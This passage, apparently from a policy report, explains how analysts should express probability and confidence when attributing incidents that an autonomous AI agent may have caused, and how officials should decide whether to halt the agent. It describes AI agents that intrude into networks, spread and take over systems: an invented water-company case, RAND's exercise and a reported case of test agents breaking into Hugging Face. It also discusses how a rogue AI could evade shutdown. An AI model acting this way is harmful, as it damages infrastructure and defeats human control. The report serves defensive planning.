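The UK bands have gaps between them, whereas the US bands touch. The gaps suit judgments that nobody could pin down to within five points, and they spare analysts from arguing over which side of a boundary an estimate falls on. They are inconvenient for calculated figures. The first analyst in the worked example put the probability of a fault at 6 percent, which has no UK term, and must round it down to "remote chance" or up to "highly unlikely". On the US scale, an estimate of exactly 20 percent fits two terms.

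The mismatch between the British and US scales could do the most harm between 40 and 45 percent. If a British and an American analyst both put the probability that autonomous AI caused an incident at 42 percent, the British analyst would call it "a realistic possibility" and the American would call it "unlikely". Two governments considering a joint halt might then believe that their analysts disagreed. The simplest remedy is to exchange the percentages.

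The UK, like the US, separately rates analytical confidence as low, moderate or high, according to how well founded the judgment is. The main risk in a joint incident is that each country's analysts will interpret the other's ratings by their own criteria. Here too, a sentence explaining the rating is less likely to be misread than the label alone.

### Three statements about one incident

In this invented incident, somebody or something has deleted a water company's maintenance records and cut off remote control of its pumps. Two separate logs show that the commands came through an account shared by a contractor's engineers and an AI agent that schedules repairs. The engineers and the agent each ran about half of the account's sessions over the past year. Two hours after local news reported the outage, the company received an anonymous demand for money. The agent's supplier has not yet sent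 the agent's instructions.

The team estimates a 65 percent chance that a human attacker caused the incident, a 28 percent chance that autonomous AI did and a 7 percent chance that a fault did. It also estimates a 50 percent chance that the agent issued the commands, whether on its own, at somebody's direction or through a fault.

The first statement is about intent, and is probable with low confidence:

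> A person probably intended the damage. We have low confidence in this judgment because the only specific evidence is a demand for money, which anyone who had heard the news could have sent.

A faulty version would be "We assess with low confidence that a person probably caused the damage." It puts the confidence level and the likelihood in one sentence, so a reader may wonder whether "low" reduces "probably" to something nearer an even chance. It also gives no reason for the low confidence. "Caused" is the wrong word because it would also cover an engineer who deleted the records by mistake, which would be a fault.

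The second statement is about who or what issued the commands, and is roughly even with moderate confidence:

> There is a roughly even chance that the AI agent issued the commands. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because two separate logs show that the same account issued them, and we know how often the agent and the engineers have each used that account.

The sentence "We have moderate confidence that the AI agent issued the commands" is faulty here because the writer uses "moderate" to mean a probability of about 50 percent, while most readers would take the sentence to mean that the agent probably did it. The opposite mistake is to write "low confidence" merely because the chances are even. The evidence in this case is fairly good, and it supports an even chance. A coin toss is the extreme example, since nobody doubts that the probability of heads is 50 percent.

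The moderate level also depends on the assumption that the usual pattern held that night. If the agent normally runs in the small hours, when the deletion happened, the estimate should rise. The team can check the agent's usual hours in the same logs within minutes.

The third statement is the one an official considering a halt will read first. It is unlikely, with low confidence, but grave if true:

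> The AI agent is unlikely to have acted without anyone directing it. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have not seen the agent's instructions, which we have requested from its supplier. If the agent did act on its own, the 60 other water companies that use it could also lose control of their pumps.

A common faulty statement is "We cannot rule out that the AI agent acted on its own, with potentially catastrophic consequences." Analysts can rule out little in the first hours, so the sentence would be equally true if the probability were 2 percent or 45 percent. Its only strong word, "catastrophic," describes the consequences, and a reader is likely to infer the missing probability from it. Some analysts deliberately mix probability with consequences by writing "likely" to make sure that somebody acts. ODNI forbids shaping a judgment to favor a policy, and officials can weigh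 the danger properly only if analysts state the probability and the consequences separately.

The three statements are consistent, though an official might at first think otherwise. There is an even chance that the agent issued the commands but only a 28 percent chance that it acted on its own, because somebody may have directed it or it may have malfunctioned. A team that reports both figures should explain this.

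The team should also say what evidence would change its judgment. A recovered instruction ordering the deletion would be near-conclusive evidence that a person was responsible. If the supplier's records instead show that the agent was only following an ordinary repair schedule, autonomous AI would become much more likely, and so would a fault, since a simple bug might have caused the agent to delete the records.

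## How officials understand and use low-confidence judgments

In the fictional water company incident, the team put the chance that the AI agent had acted on its own at 28 percent and described this as "unlikely". In experiments, many readers take that word to mean close to an even chance. They interpret numbers more accurately, and officials make sensible use of an analyst's doubts when the analyst explains them. The label "low confidence" on its own has been tested much less, and two public disputes in 2025 suggest that it is easy to misuse.

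### What readers take "likely" and "unlikely" to mean

In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested how 1,202 Canadian and American adults interpreted NATO's scale for intelligence reports, in which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent. Participants saw the scale and then read an invented forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a range or both, and each participant estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

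| What the forecast gave | Estimates inside the intended range | Estimates of 49 to 51 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Among people who saw only the word, the median estimate was close to 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely", so the typical reader could hardly tell them apart. Participants could look at the scale again before answering, and about half did. Checking it helped people who had only the word, but they still did worse than people who had the range in the sentence. Putting a numerical range beside each judgment therefore works better than defining the terms at the front of a report.

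Adding the word to the range brought no benefit and may even do harm. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 test in which people read about the side effects of a cancer treatment. Those who saw "common" next to "up to 1 in 10" overestimated the risk far more than those who saw only the figure.

Almost a third of the people who read the range still gave an estimate outside it. Some were probably careless, as about 19 percent of all participants gave a best estimate below their own lowest figure or above their own highest. The participants were also ordinary members of an online panel. An official with a real decision to make would presumably read more closely, though perhaps in more of a hurry.

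Experiments have given mixed results on whether giving a range also narrows what each reader thinks the analyst could mean. In Mandel and Irwin's test, the gap between a person's lowest and highest figures averaged 32 points, and the format made no clear difference. But in 2009 David Budescu and colleagues found narrower gaps when they put the range inside sentences from reports on climate change. The range also drew people's estimates away from 50 percent and towards the intended figure, and later tests in 24 countries again found better agreement.

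A 2019 experiment by Wintle and colleagues repeated the comparison with the US intelligence terms, and again the range in the sentence worked better. Their scoring penalized readers who gave a narrower range than the official one. This seems unfair, since someone who takes "even chance" to mean 45 to 55 percent has understood it well. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021), Mandel and Irwin rescored the answers without this penalty. Agreement rose, but they still concluded that the agencies' current methods fail to give writers and readers a shared meaning.

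Another remedy is to choose better words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) measured what numbers people attach to each probability phrase and built scales from the results. Readers understood these scales better than those of the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence.

If officials read probabilities given in words, without numbers, as closer to 50 percent than the analyst intended, they will overestimate the least likely causes. Autonomous AI will often be one of these, so they may think a halt is better justified than the analyst meant to suggest.

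### Whether numbers make officials reckless

Agencies have avoided numbers partly because they fear that a percentage makes a guess look scientific. In a 2015 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood in its products. If the fear is justified, officials who read numbers should be quicker to act and less willing to wait for more information.

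Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested how 407 national security officials responded to probabilities given in words or in numbers. The officials, mostly US military officers, were taking advanced courses. They read about proposed operations and rated their support for acting and their support for waiting, each on a scale from 1 to 7. They were randomly assigned to read the probabilities as words or as numbers. In one version of a hostage rescue, for example, they read either that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site or that there was a 65 percent chance they were there.

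Of the officials, 199 read only that version. Average support for the rescue was 5.3 among those who read words and 4.5 among those who read numbers, while average support for waiting was 3.1 and 4.1. The other 208 officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces, with varying odds. Across all these cases, support was only 0.1 lower among those who read numbers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in the 65 percent version of the hostage rescue, it was about 0.9 lower, similar to the drop in the first group.

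Numerical probabilities did not make the officials more willing to act, though the evidence that numbers made them more cautious comes mainly from one scenario. An experiment with 1,458 online participants offers some further evidence of caution. Numbers lowered participants' support for action by 0.45 on average, and most when the odds were middling. A plausible explanation is that someone who favors a rescue can take "likely" to mean 80 or 90 percent, but can't do that with "65 percent". Friedman and colleagues add that more caution isn't always better, since sometimes the right decision is to act on incomplete information. Waiting for certainty while an AI agent spreads to other networks would be a mistake, for example.

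Estimating in numbers may make people's judgments worse. In a second experiment, participants estimated probabilities for foreign policy questions, using either percentages or seven standard phrases. Those who used percentages were more overconfident, and the effect was strongest among the poorest estimators. This may be fairly easy to correct. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their estimates.

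### The three parts of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that a single low-to-high confidence scale mixes three separate things, each useful for a different part of a decision.

#### Reliability of the available evidence

The reliability of evidence is the extent to which a judgment rests on facts about the particular case instead of the analyst's prior beliefs. A team that uses only its base-rate sheet to judge that there is "almost no chance" autonomous AI caused an outage has little reliable evidence, even if the estimate is sound.

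In standard decision theory, the reliability of the evidence behind a probability doesn't directly change the best choice, because a 5 percent chance gets the same weight whatever its source. Reliability still matters ethically and politically, since many people think a government should have concrete evidence before it harms anyone.

In 2007, for example, CIA Director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden had no doubt that it belonged to a weapons program, but he gave the judgment low confidence because analysts could find no other part of one, such as a plant to extract plutonium. Bush replied that he would not strike because his policy of preemption required an imminent threat. Hayden's reasons for both his near-certainty and his low confidence were clear, and Bush seems to have understood him, although ODNI's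 paper called that combination nonsensical.

#### Range of reasonable opinion

Informed people can differ widely about the right probability. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was living in the compound at Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 percent, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60.

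When Obama asked about the gap between the two figures, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after a run of successes, while he had become wary of circumstantial evidence after the mistakes about Iraq's weapons. Averaging the figures would have hidden these reasons.

#### Responsiveness to new information

One part of confidence is how far the judgment could move if the analysts had more time, which depends on what they can realistically find out. A judgment about whether two countries will go to war within ten years may rest on very thin evidence, but another month of study would hardly change it. The limit on reversals in the section on the US standard applies only to this part of confidence.

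In the autumn of 2010, Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound. By the next spring, the evidence was still circumstantial and his advisers still disagreed, but officials had run out of ways to gather more intelligence, and waiting longer raised the risk that the occupants would leave.

In the Syrian case, the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon and analysts could keep watching it, so waiting carried little risk. Friedman and Zeckhauser believe this also influenced Bush's decision. Hayden's low confidence may therefore have mattered less than his account suggests.

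### Acting or waiting

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials would use these distinctions. In August 2016, 223 people at the National War College, most of them military officers, read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Each scenario gave a probability that differed by 15 percentage points between versions. In one sentence, analysts also said how much reliable evidence they had, how much they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment.

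The officials were more willing to act when the probability was higher, when the analysts agreed, and when further investigation was unlikely to change the assessment. More reliable evidence also seemed to raise support, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reliability mattered most when officials judged whether a decision would be hard to defend to the public.

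The table shows how strongly officials agreed, on average, that decision makers should gather more information first. The scale runs from 1 to 7.

| | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.2 | 4.3 |

Officials wanted to wait when the analysts expected to learn more, whether or not the analysts agreed. When there was little left to learn, officials were noticeably readier to decide, but only if the analysts agreed. This is sensible, except perhaps when analysts disagree and have little left to learn, because further study would then do little to settle the disagreement.

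Of the three scenarios, the restriction on air travel is the closest to a halt, because it would disrupt many people who had done nothing wrong. It also had the least support, averaging 2.7, compared with 4.9 for the hostage rescue. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against drawing strong conclusions from such levels, since real decisions involve many other pressures, but the figure suggests that officials may not order a halt on the basis of a weak attribution alone.

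A more important limit for attribution is that the officials in the experiment read plain phrases such as "little reliable evidence" and never saw the words "low confidence". The experiment therefore shows that officials can use the reasons behind a confidence level, but not that they would infer those reasons from the label.

Incident analysts can probably supply all three parts, since untrained people can tell them apart. Friedman and Zeckhauser also asked 1,000 online participants to make political forecasts and rate each one from 1 to 5 on the three parts of confidence. People gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and in a quarter of cases two of the ratings differed by at least three points. The differences followed a pattern. When forecasting the 2016 presidential election, for instance, people tended to think that they had plenty of reliable information and were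 unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree.

### War games with uncertain attackers

In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the results of three war games about deadly cyberattacks on the United States. Harding and Dickson's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* describes how senior experts from government, industry and research played cabinet members meeting in the crisis. At the end, the organizers asked them whether the country was at war.

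| Suspect | What happened | What players knew about the attacker | Said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Blackouts in winter; a few indirect deaths | One security company blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another blamed activists; the intelligence agencies had reached no judgment | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago, with deaths; blockade of Taiwan | US agencies judged with low confidence that the attackers were based in China | 9 of 11 |
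| Iran | Hoover Dam breached; thousands dead | Intelligence agencies blamed Iran with high confidence | 8 of 9 |

According to Harding, the less certain the players were that a government was responsible, the slower and more tentative their response was. In the Iran game they called for military strikes at once, but in the Russia game they considered smaller steps, such as sending troops to Poland, and some wanted to wait for a definite attribution.

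But the games can't show how much of this restraint came from the doubt, because Iran's attack also killed far more people, and Iran is much weaker than Russia or China. Harding's team acknowledges this and wants to run 30 to 40 more games that change one factor at a time.

Players didn't always show this restraint. Six of the ten players in the Russia game said that the country was at war, although its intelligence agencies couldn't yet say who had attacked it. One argued that "we should be willing to jump the gun" and blame Russia publicly. Russia had just renewed its offensive in Ukraine, which made it an obvious suspect. In the China game, the move against Taiwan similarly seemed to make players less inclined to question who had poisoned the water. After a month of headlines about rogue AI agents, an official could likewise be too quick to blame an AI for an incident. The scenario's writers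 had decided that Russia was guilty, so the game couldn't show the consequences of a wrong guess.

The organizers were surprised that players didn't ask what the attacker had intended. When prompted, most said intent made no difference, because they had to deal with the results. That may be reasonable for an attack by a foreign government, but it would be a serious gap in an AI incident, where attribution depends on intent. No game included an AI system as a suspect, though the next section describes a RAND exercise on rogue AI agents.

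### Low confidence heard as "false": Iran, June 2025

On June 22, 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump announced that they had been obliterated. Two days later, the press reported on a leaked early DIA assessment, which estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months.

Headlines reported the estimate without its confidence level. The White House called the assessment wrong, and officials then stressed that it was preliminary and made with low confidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed out that the report listed information gaps and rested on several key assumptions. On June 25, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that new intelligence showed severe damage and that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.

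Hegseth's description was fair, and it was probably the most useful thing the public learned about the report. But low confidence meant only that the estimate of a few months had weak support, not that a much longer delay was more likely. The evidence was too thin to show whether the program had survived or been destroyed, so the claim that it had been destroyed needed separate evidence. Ratcliffe said that he had some, but the public could not examine it.

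The argument over whether the DIA was right drew attention away from the fact that its assessment was only days old and would be revised. It would have been more useful to ask what evidence the analysts still needed and how soon they expected to get it. A similar distraction could follow an AI incident. If a first report gives a 28 percent chance, with low confidence, that autonomous AI was the cause, the company that runs the agent may cite "low confidence" as though it showed the agent was not responsible.

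### Low confidence heard as permission: COVID-19, January 2025

For years the CIA said it could not decide whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with laboratory research or natural infection from animals. On January 25, 2025, two days after Ratcliffe became director, it announced that it now assessed with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, though both remained plausible. Officials said the change did not rest on new intelligence, and the review had begun under the previous administration.

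The wording was easy to misread. "More likely than" covers everything from 51 to 99 percent, so readers couldn't tell whether the CIA leaned slightly or heavily towards a laboratory origin. The announcement also put the likelihood and the confidence level in one sentence, which ICD 203 forbids in analytic reports.

Many headlines accurately said the CIA now favored the lab leak theory but left out that its confidence was low. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the announcement and said the most important thing now was to make China pay. He had long believed in a laboratory origin, so the CIA's judgment probably didn't change his mind, but it gave him official support for a step that needs much stronger evidence than a low-confidence comparison.

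The table compares the three low-confidence judgments using Friedman and Zeckhauser's three parts. The entries are rough, because they rely on public accounts.

| Judgment | Evidence about the case | Agreement | Could it soon change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's reactor is part of a weapons program (2007) | No other part of the program found | Broad | Possibly; analysts could keep watching |
| Strikes set Iran back by months (2025) | Early and incomplete | CIA director disagreed the next day | Yes, within weeks |
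| Research-related origin of COVID-19 is more likely (2025) | No new intelligence | Agencies divided | Probably not |

An official who heard only "low confidence" could not have told these cases apart, yet the advice about waiting in the last column is opposite. Waiting a few weeks made sense for the Iranian estimate but was unlikely to settle the origin of COVID-19. Most attributions in the first hours of an AI incident resemble the Iranian case, because one reply from an AI company may completely change the attribution.

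### Low confidence heard as "improbable"

The third misreading is to take "low confidence" to mean low probability, which a busy reader can easily do. The opposite error, reading "high confidence" as "very likely", is better documented. The mistaken 2002 judgment about Iraq's weapons programs, for instance, carried "high confidence". Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant a 90 percent chance, or a 60 percent chance on which most analysts agreed. In public debate the judgment became a "slam dunk", and hardly anyone asked what "high confidence" meant. Readers who make this error will probably also read "low confidence" as "unlikely".

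At the water company, the team's main finding was a low-confidence judgment that a person had probably intended the damage. An official who took "low" to mean improbable would conclude that a person was probably not responsible, and might then see the AI agent as the obvious remaining suspect.

No experiment has measured how often officials make any of these three mistakes. Iran and COVID-19 were also unusually political cases, in which people who disliked a finding stressed its low confidence and those who liked it tended not to mention the confidence level. Officials may make fewer of these mistakes in private briefings. Hayden told Bush what the analysts had looked for and failed to find, so the president didn't have to work out what "low" meant.

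## Briefing an official who may order a halt

Unlike the CSIS war games, RAND's 2025 exercise Robot Insurgency had an AI system among the suspects. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, each with different players, who had to advise the president on an attack before anyone knew who or what had caused it.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

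Each run took two hours. In each, 11 to 14 players acted as the cabinet members who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people have died. Other countries report similar attacks, and the government can't work out who is responsible.

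The second turn is set a week later, when the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and nobody knows their motives.

In the first turn, every group discussed who was the likeliest culprit, because each suspect called for a different response.

| Suspected cause | What players wanted to do | What they wanted from China |
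|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan | To deter it |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | To join the coalition |
| Autonomous AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Immediate cooperation |

The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help lock down the world's networks.

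Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards aggressive and preventive steps, even disruptive ones. In the CSIS games, by contrast, doubt about the attacker made players slower to respond. An official in the first hours of an incident has both kinds of doubt, which could lead to either haste or delay.

Four runs are enough to show that the problem isn't limited to one group of players, but they are weak evidence of how real officials would decide. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and in one run nine of the 12 were junior analysts. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs, and the report doesn't give the number of players who favored each option. The players had also come to an exercise about advanced AI, so they presumably suspected an AI system sooner than a real cabinet would.

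Autonomous AI was the cause in every run of RAND's exercise, so the runs don't show what happens when officials shut down AI systems and a human attacker is responsible. The players also had no probabilities or confidence levels. RAND is considering further runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly, which would at least show whether better attribution changes their decisions.

### Steps that suit every cause

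The players also looked for what they called no-regret options, which they would choose no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

"No-regret" is too generous a label for some of these. The main suspects were China, terrorists and a rogue AI agent. If the cause was a fault, isolating a data center would cut off its customers for nothing. Cheaper steps come closer to suiting every cause:

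| Step | If autonomous AI is the cause | If a human attacker is | If a fault is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the logs and the affected machines | Helps to show whose agents they were | Preserves evidence for the police | Helps to find what broke |
| Replace passwords and access keys | Closes one route to the agents | Closes one route to the intruder | Does little, at little cost |
| Send server names, accounts and times to AI developers | May identify the agents within hours | May expose an attacker's account | Helps to exclude an AI system |
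| Switch essential services to backup or manual control | Keeps them running | Keeps them running | Keeps them running |
| Prepare a halt without ordering it | Shortens the delay if a halt is needed | Lets a developer close the attacker's account sooner | Wastes a few hours of staff time |

Hugging Face had taken several steps of this kind before it published its disclosure. It had replaced stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. These steps made sense even though Hugging Face was wrong about who was behind the intrusion.

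Preparing a halt means finding out which systems to stop, who can stop them and what else would stop with them. The players in RAND's exercise didn't know which machines were most at risk, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them abroad, that make and run the machines.

Stopping a model can be slow even for the company that owns it. OpenAI says it blocked the ExploitGym test from running on July 20, the day it discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff reported shutting down all work with that family of models by July 23, but the company did not stop all training and use of the main model until July 25. On July 29 it shut down another version that staff had missed. A government that starts looking for the people who can carry out a halt only after ordering one would probably take longer.

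### Halting now or waiting

Sixty other companies use the same AI agent as the fictional water company to schedule repairs. The official could order all of them to switch it off tonight, or wait until morning, when the supplier has promised to send the agent's instructions. Suppose the instructions will show whether the agent acted on its own, and the official, after waiting, will order a halt only if it did.

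The choice depends on the probability p that autonomous AI is the cause, the harm C from a needless halt (such as missed repairs at 60 companies), and the added damage d that the agent would do overnight if it were the cause and nobody stopped it.

| | The agent acted on its own | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | Cost of the halt | C |
| Wait until morning | Cost of the halt, plus d | Nothing |

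If the agent is responsible, the official has to halt it sooner or later, so the cost of that halt is the same in both rows and cancels out. Halting now is better when:

p × d > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as p > C / (C + d). If the overnight damage (d) would be three times as bad as a needless halt (C), then C = 1, d = 3 and the threshold is 25 percent. The team's estimate here is 28 percent, the same as the first analyst's result in the worked example on base rates. At that probability, the expected loss is 0.84 from waiting and 0.72 from halting, so the official should halt. At 20 percent, the expected loss is 0.60 from waiting and 0.80 from halting, so it is better to wait.

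The US standard's word "unlikely" covers estimates on both sides of this 25 percent threshold, so the official needs a number, though not always a precise one. In the worked example, two analysts reached 28 and 73 percent from the same clues. Both figures are above the threshold, so the official could order the halt without settling their dispute. With d = 1, the threshold would be 50 percent, and the decision would depend on which estimate the official accepted.

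Few officials will be able to put a figure on C or d, but they can use the rule to ask how much worse a night's delay would have to be than a needless halt to justify halting. The answer is 2.6 times at a probability of 28 percent and 19 times at 5 percent. Many people could say whether an outage at several water companies would be three times as bad as a night of missed repairs, even if they couldn't put a price on either.

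An attribution team can estimate p, but engineers are better placed to judge d, and the companies that use the agent know most about C. OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let a test keep running shows why d needs as much attention as p. Staff already knew that the test's agents were behind the scanning, and stopping one test would have caused little disruption, but they presumably saw no great harm in letting it continue. Two weeks later, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face.

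Officials can also discuss thresholds before an incident. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. The players knew that criminals were exploiting a fictional AI model. Without agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, they still spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, and officials who don't know the cause would have even more to debate.

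#### When waiting reveals little

The supplier's records may be incomplete, or nobody may ever find out what happened. Suppose that the morning brings an answer only half the time, and that the official would order a halt anyway if no answer came. Waiting then avoids a needless halt only half as often. If r is the chance of getting an answer, the rule becomes:

p × d > r × (1 − p) × C

With r at 0.5, the threshold falls from 25 to about 14 percent, so even 20 percent favors halting now.

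If the cause will never be established, the choice is between halting and never halting. The disruption from the halt, C, no longer cancels out, because never halting avoids it. Halting is then worthwhile when p × D > C, where D is all the damage that the halt would prevent. If D is three times C, the threshold is 33 percent and an estimate of 28 percent doesn't justify a halt. If the agent could keep doing damage for weeks and D is ten times C, the threshold is 10 percent.

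#### When a halt can be partial or temporary

The official could also order the water companies to stop the agent from sending commands to pumps but let it keep drafting repair schedules. Suppose this prevents 80 percent of the overnight damage, and causes a loss of 0.2 if it proves needless. The table gives the average loss from each choice if the cause will be known by morning, with the lowest in bold.

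| Probability of autonomous AI | Wait | Partial halt | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **0.15** | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.60 | **0.28** | 0.80 |
| 28% | 0.84 | **0.31** | 0.72 |
| 73% | 2.19 | 0.49 | **0.27** |

The partial halt is best for any probability between about 8 and 57 percent, which includes many first-hour estimates. The official therefore gains more from finding a way to restrict the agent with little disruption than from learning whether the probability is 20 or 28 percent. This assumes that the partial halt works as described, since an agent that can send commands by another route would continue to do harm.

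A halt that the official can lift after a few hours also does less harm than one that lasts for weeks. If the harm from a short halt is 0.3, for example, the threshold drops to 9 percent. But lifting the order doesn't undo all the harm, since a repair crew that stayed at home may have missed a burst main, and restarting can be slow. OpenAI let its models back into use one workload at a time, with new restrictions on each.

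#### When a halt would miss the cause

The calculation so far has treated a halt as useless against a human attacker, which is correct if the attacker is working by hand or using a downloaded model. A halt may even help the attacker by depriving defenders of AI tools, which would make C larger. If C is 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 40 percent, and a 28 percent probability no longer justifies a halt.

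If a person is directing the water company's own agent, however, switching off the agent takes away the attacker's tool. The team put the chance that the agent had issued the commands at 50 percent, including cases in which somebody directed it or it malfunctioned. For this halt, p should therefore be between 28 and 50 percent. It would be below 50 if an attacker could log in to the shared account and carry on by hand. The official should ask how likely the halt is to stop the harm, which may differ from the probability of autonomous AI.

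A halt can also fail to stop an AI system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut off its electricity quickly enough. Somebody would first have to find the machines it was running on. Backup generators might then keep those machines on, as on-site power did at data centers in two recent cases when the grid connection failed. If the companies didn't cooperate, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts. A halt with an even chance of working prevents half as much damage on average as one certain to work, so d falls from 3 to 1.5 and the threshold again rises to 40 percent.

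#### Why low confidence doesn't settle the matter

The rule uses a probability but no confidence level. The official's best guess is the same whether a team reports 28 percent with high confidence or with low confidence. A team that distrusts its evidence should already have moved its estimate closer to the base rate. If the official then discounts the estimate because confidence is low, they count the same doubt twice.

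The reasons for the low confidence matter, as they did for the Iranian and COVID-19 judgments, because they affect what waiting would achieve. If the supplier's records will arrive by morning, the official has to weigh some value in waiting against the overnight damage. If the intruder wiped the only logs, the official gains nothing by waiting.

A player in one of the war games that Harding describes wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". A partial halt, together with the steps that are appropriate whatever the cause, comes close to doing both.

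### A model briefing for July 16

The page below is an example of the briefing an official could have received on the evening of July 16, 2026. All its evidence comes from Hugging Face's disclosure. The three analysts, their estimates and the times are invented.

> **Hugging Face intrusion: provisional judgment**
>
> Analysis team, July 16, 2026, 20:00 UTC. Next revision at 02:00 UTC.
>
> AI agents almost certainly carried out the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed today (97 percent). A person very likely directed them (82 percent), but there is a 15 percent chance that they acted without direction. If so, they may be inside other organizations too, and the company that runs them may not know.
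>
> | Cause | Average estimate | Range |
> |---|---|---|
> | Human attacker directing AI agents | 82% | 67–92% |
> | Autonomous AI | 15% | 5–30% |
> | Fault | 2% | 2% |
> | Human attacker working by hand | 1% | 1% |
>
> *Confidence.* We have moderate confidence in the judgment that AI agents were involved. It rests on more than 17,000 recorded events, but only Hugging Face has examined them. We have low confidence in the judgment that a person directed the agents. Nothing published today shows who, if anyone, directed them, so we are relying on past intrusions, nearly all of which had a person behind them.
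>
> *Gaps.* We do not know which model the agents used, who was running it, which internal datasets they opened, or whether they are active elsewhere. Hugging Face says it has removed the intruder from its own systems.
>
> *What would change this judgment.* We have asked Hugging Face for the server names, accounts and datasets involved, and expect an answer by 02:00. If an AI developer recognizes a server or account as its own, the chance of autonomous AI will rise to about 90 percent. If every large developer says that none are its own, it will fall to about 8 percent. A message in which a person names Hugging Face as a target would almost rule out autonomous AI. We will report any of these findings within minutes.
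>
> *Dissent.* One analyst puts autonomous AI at 30 percent, because the agents' software appears to be built on a security-research tool, which a company testing its own model would be likely to use. The other two analysts reply that criminals can use the same tools.
>
> **From the response staff, who took no part in the analysis**
>
> These steps make sense whatever the cause:
>
> - asking the large AI developers to check tonight whether they were running tests of hacking skill on the dates of the intrusion, and to name somebody who can stop such tests within the hour
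> - asking Hugging Face and the developers to keep their logs
> - telling government offices that use Hugging Face to replace their access tokens and check their accounts
>
> We do not know which model to stop, so a halt tonight would have to cover every developer. We recommend considering a halt at 02:00, or sooner if a developer recognizes its agents.

The 90 and 8 percent figures are the invented reply rates from the section on doing the analysis in hours. In a real incident, the team would need its own estimate of how reliably developers recognize their agents.

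The page lists the wrong culprit as most likely. That alone doesn't make the estimate bad, because an outcome given a 15 percent chance should happen about one time in seven. The page would still have been useful, since it includes a recommendation to ask AI developers about their own tests, which nobody seems to have done on July 16. If OpenAI had checked its tests that night, it might have stopped them before its agents attacked its own systems on July 19.

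The briefing should include the dissent because it could change the decision. At 15 percent, a halt makes sense if the delay would be at least 5.7 times as bad as a needless halt. At the dissenting analyst's 30 percent, the delay need only be 2.3 times as bad. An official who saw only the average wouldn't know that one of the three analysts' estimates supported a halt much more strongly.

People other than the analysts recommend whether to halt, because ODNI bars analysts from letting a preferred policy influence their judgments. Analysts may still point out implications, such as the risk that the agents are inside other organizations. Keeping the roles separate matters more when the threshold is known. If analysts know that an estimate of 25 percent leads to a halt, one who wants a halt is tempted to write 26 instead of 24. The team should therefore record its estimates before the response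 staff work out a threshold.

### Whether officials would use the detail

An official with ten minutes may read only the first paragraph, so the model page puts the 15 percent and its consequences there. ODNI also tells analysts to present a clear main message up front.

Players in exercises asked for this kind of detail. RAND's players wanted to know who had built or owned the AI agents and whether the attack was an accident. In the Russia and China games at CSIS, players were frustrated that they had nothing better to tell the public. One player in the China game said it was critical to "acknowledge what we don't know" and not to overreact. But players in a two-hour exercise have few other demands on their attention, and nobody has tested a page like this on officials in a real emergency, so the objection may turn out to be right about some officials.

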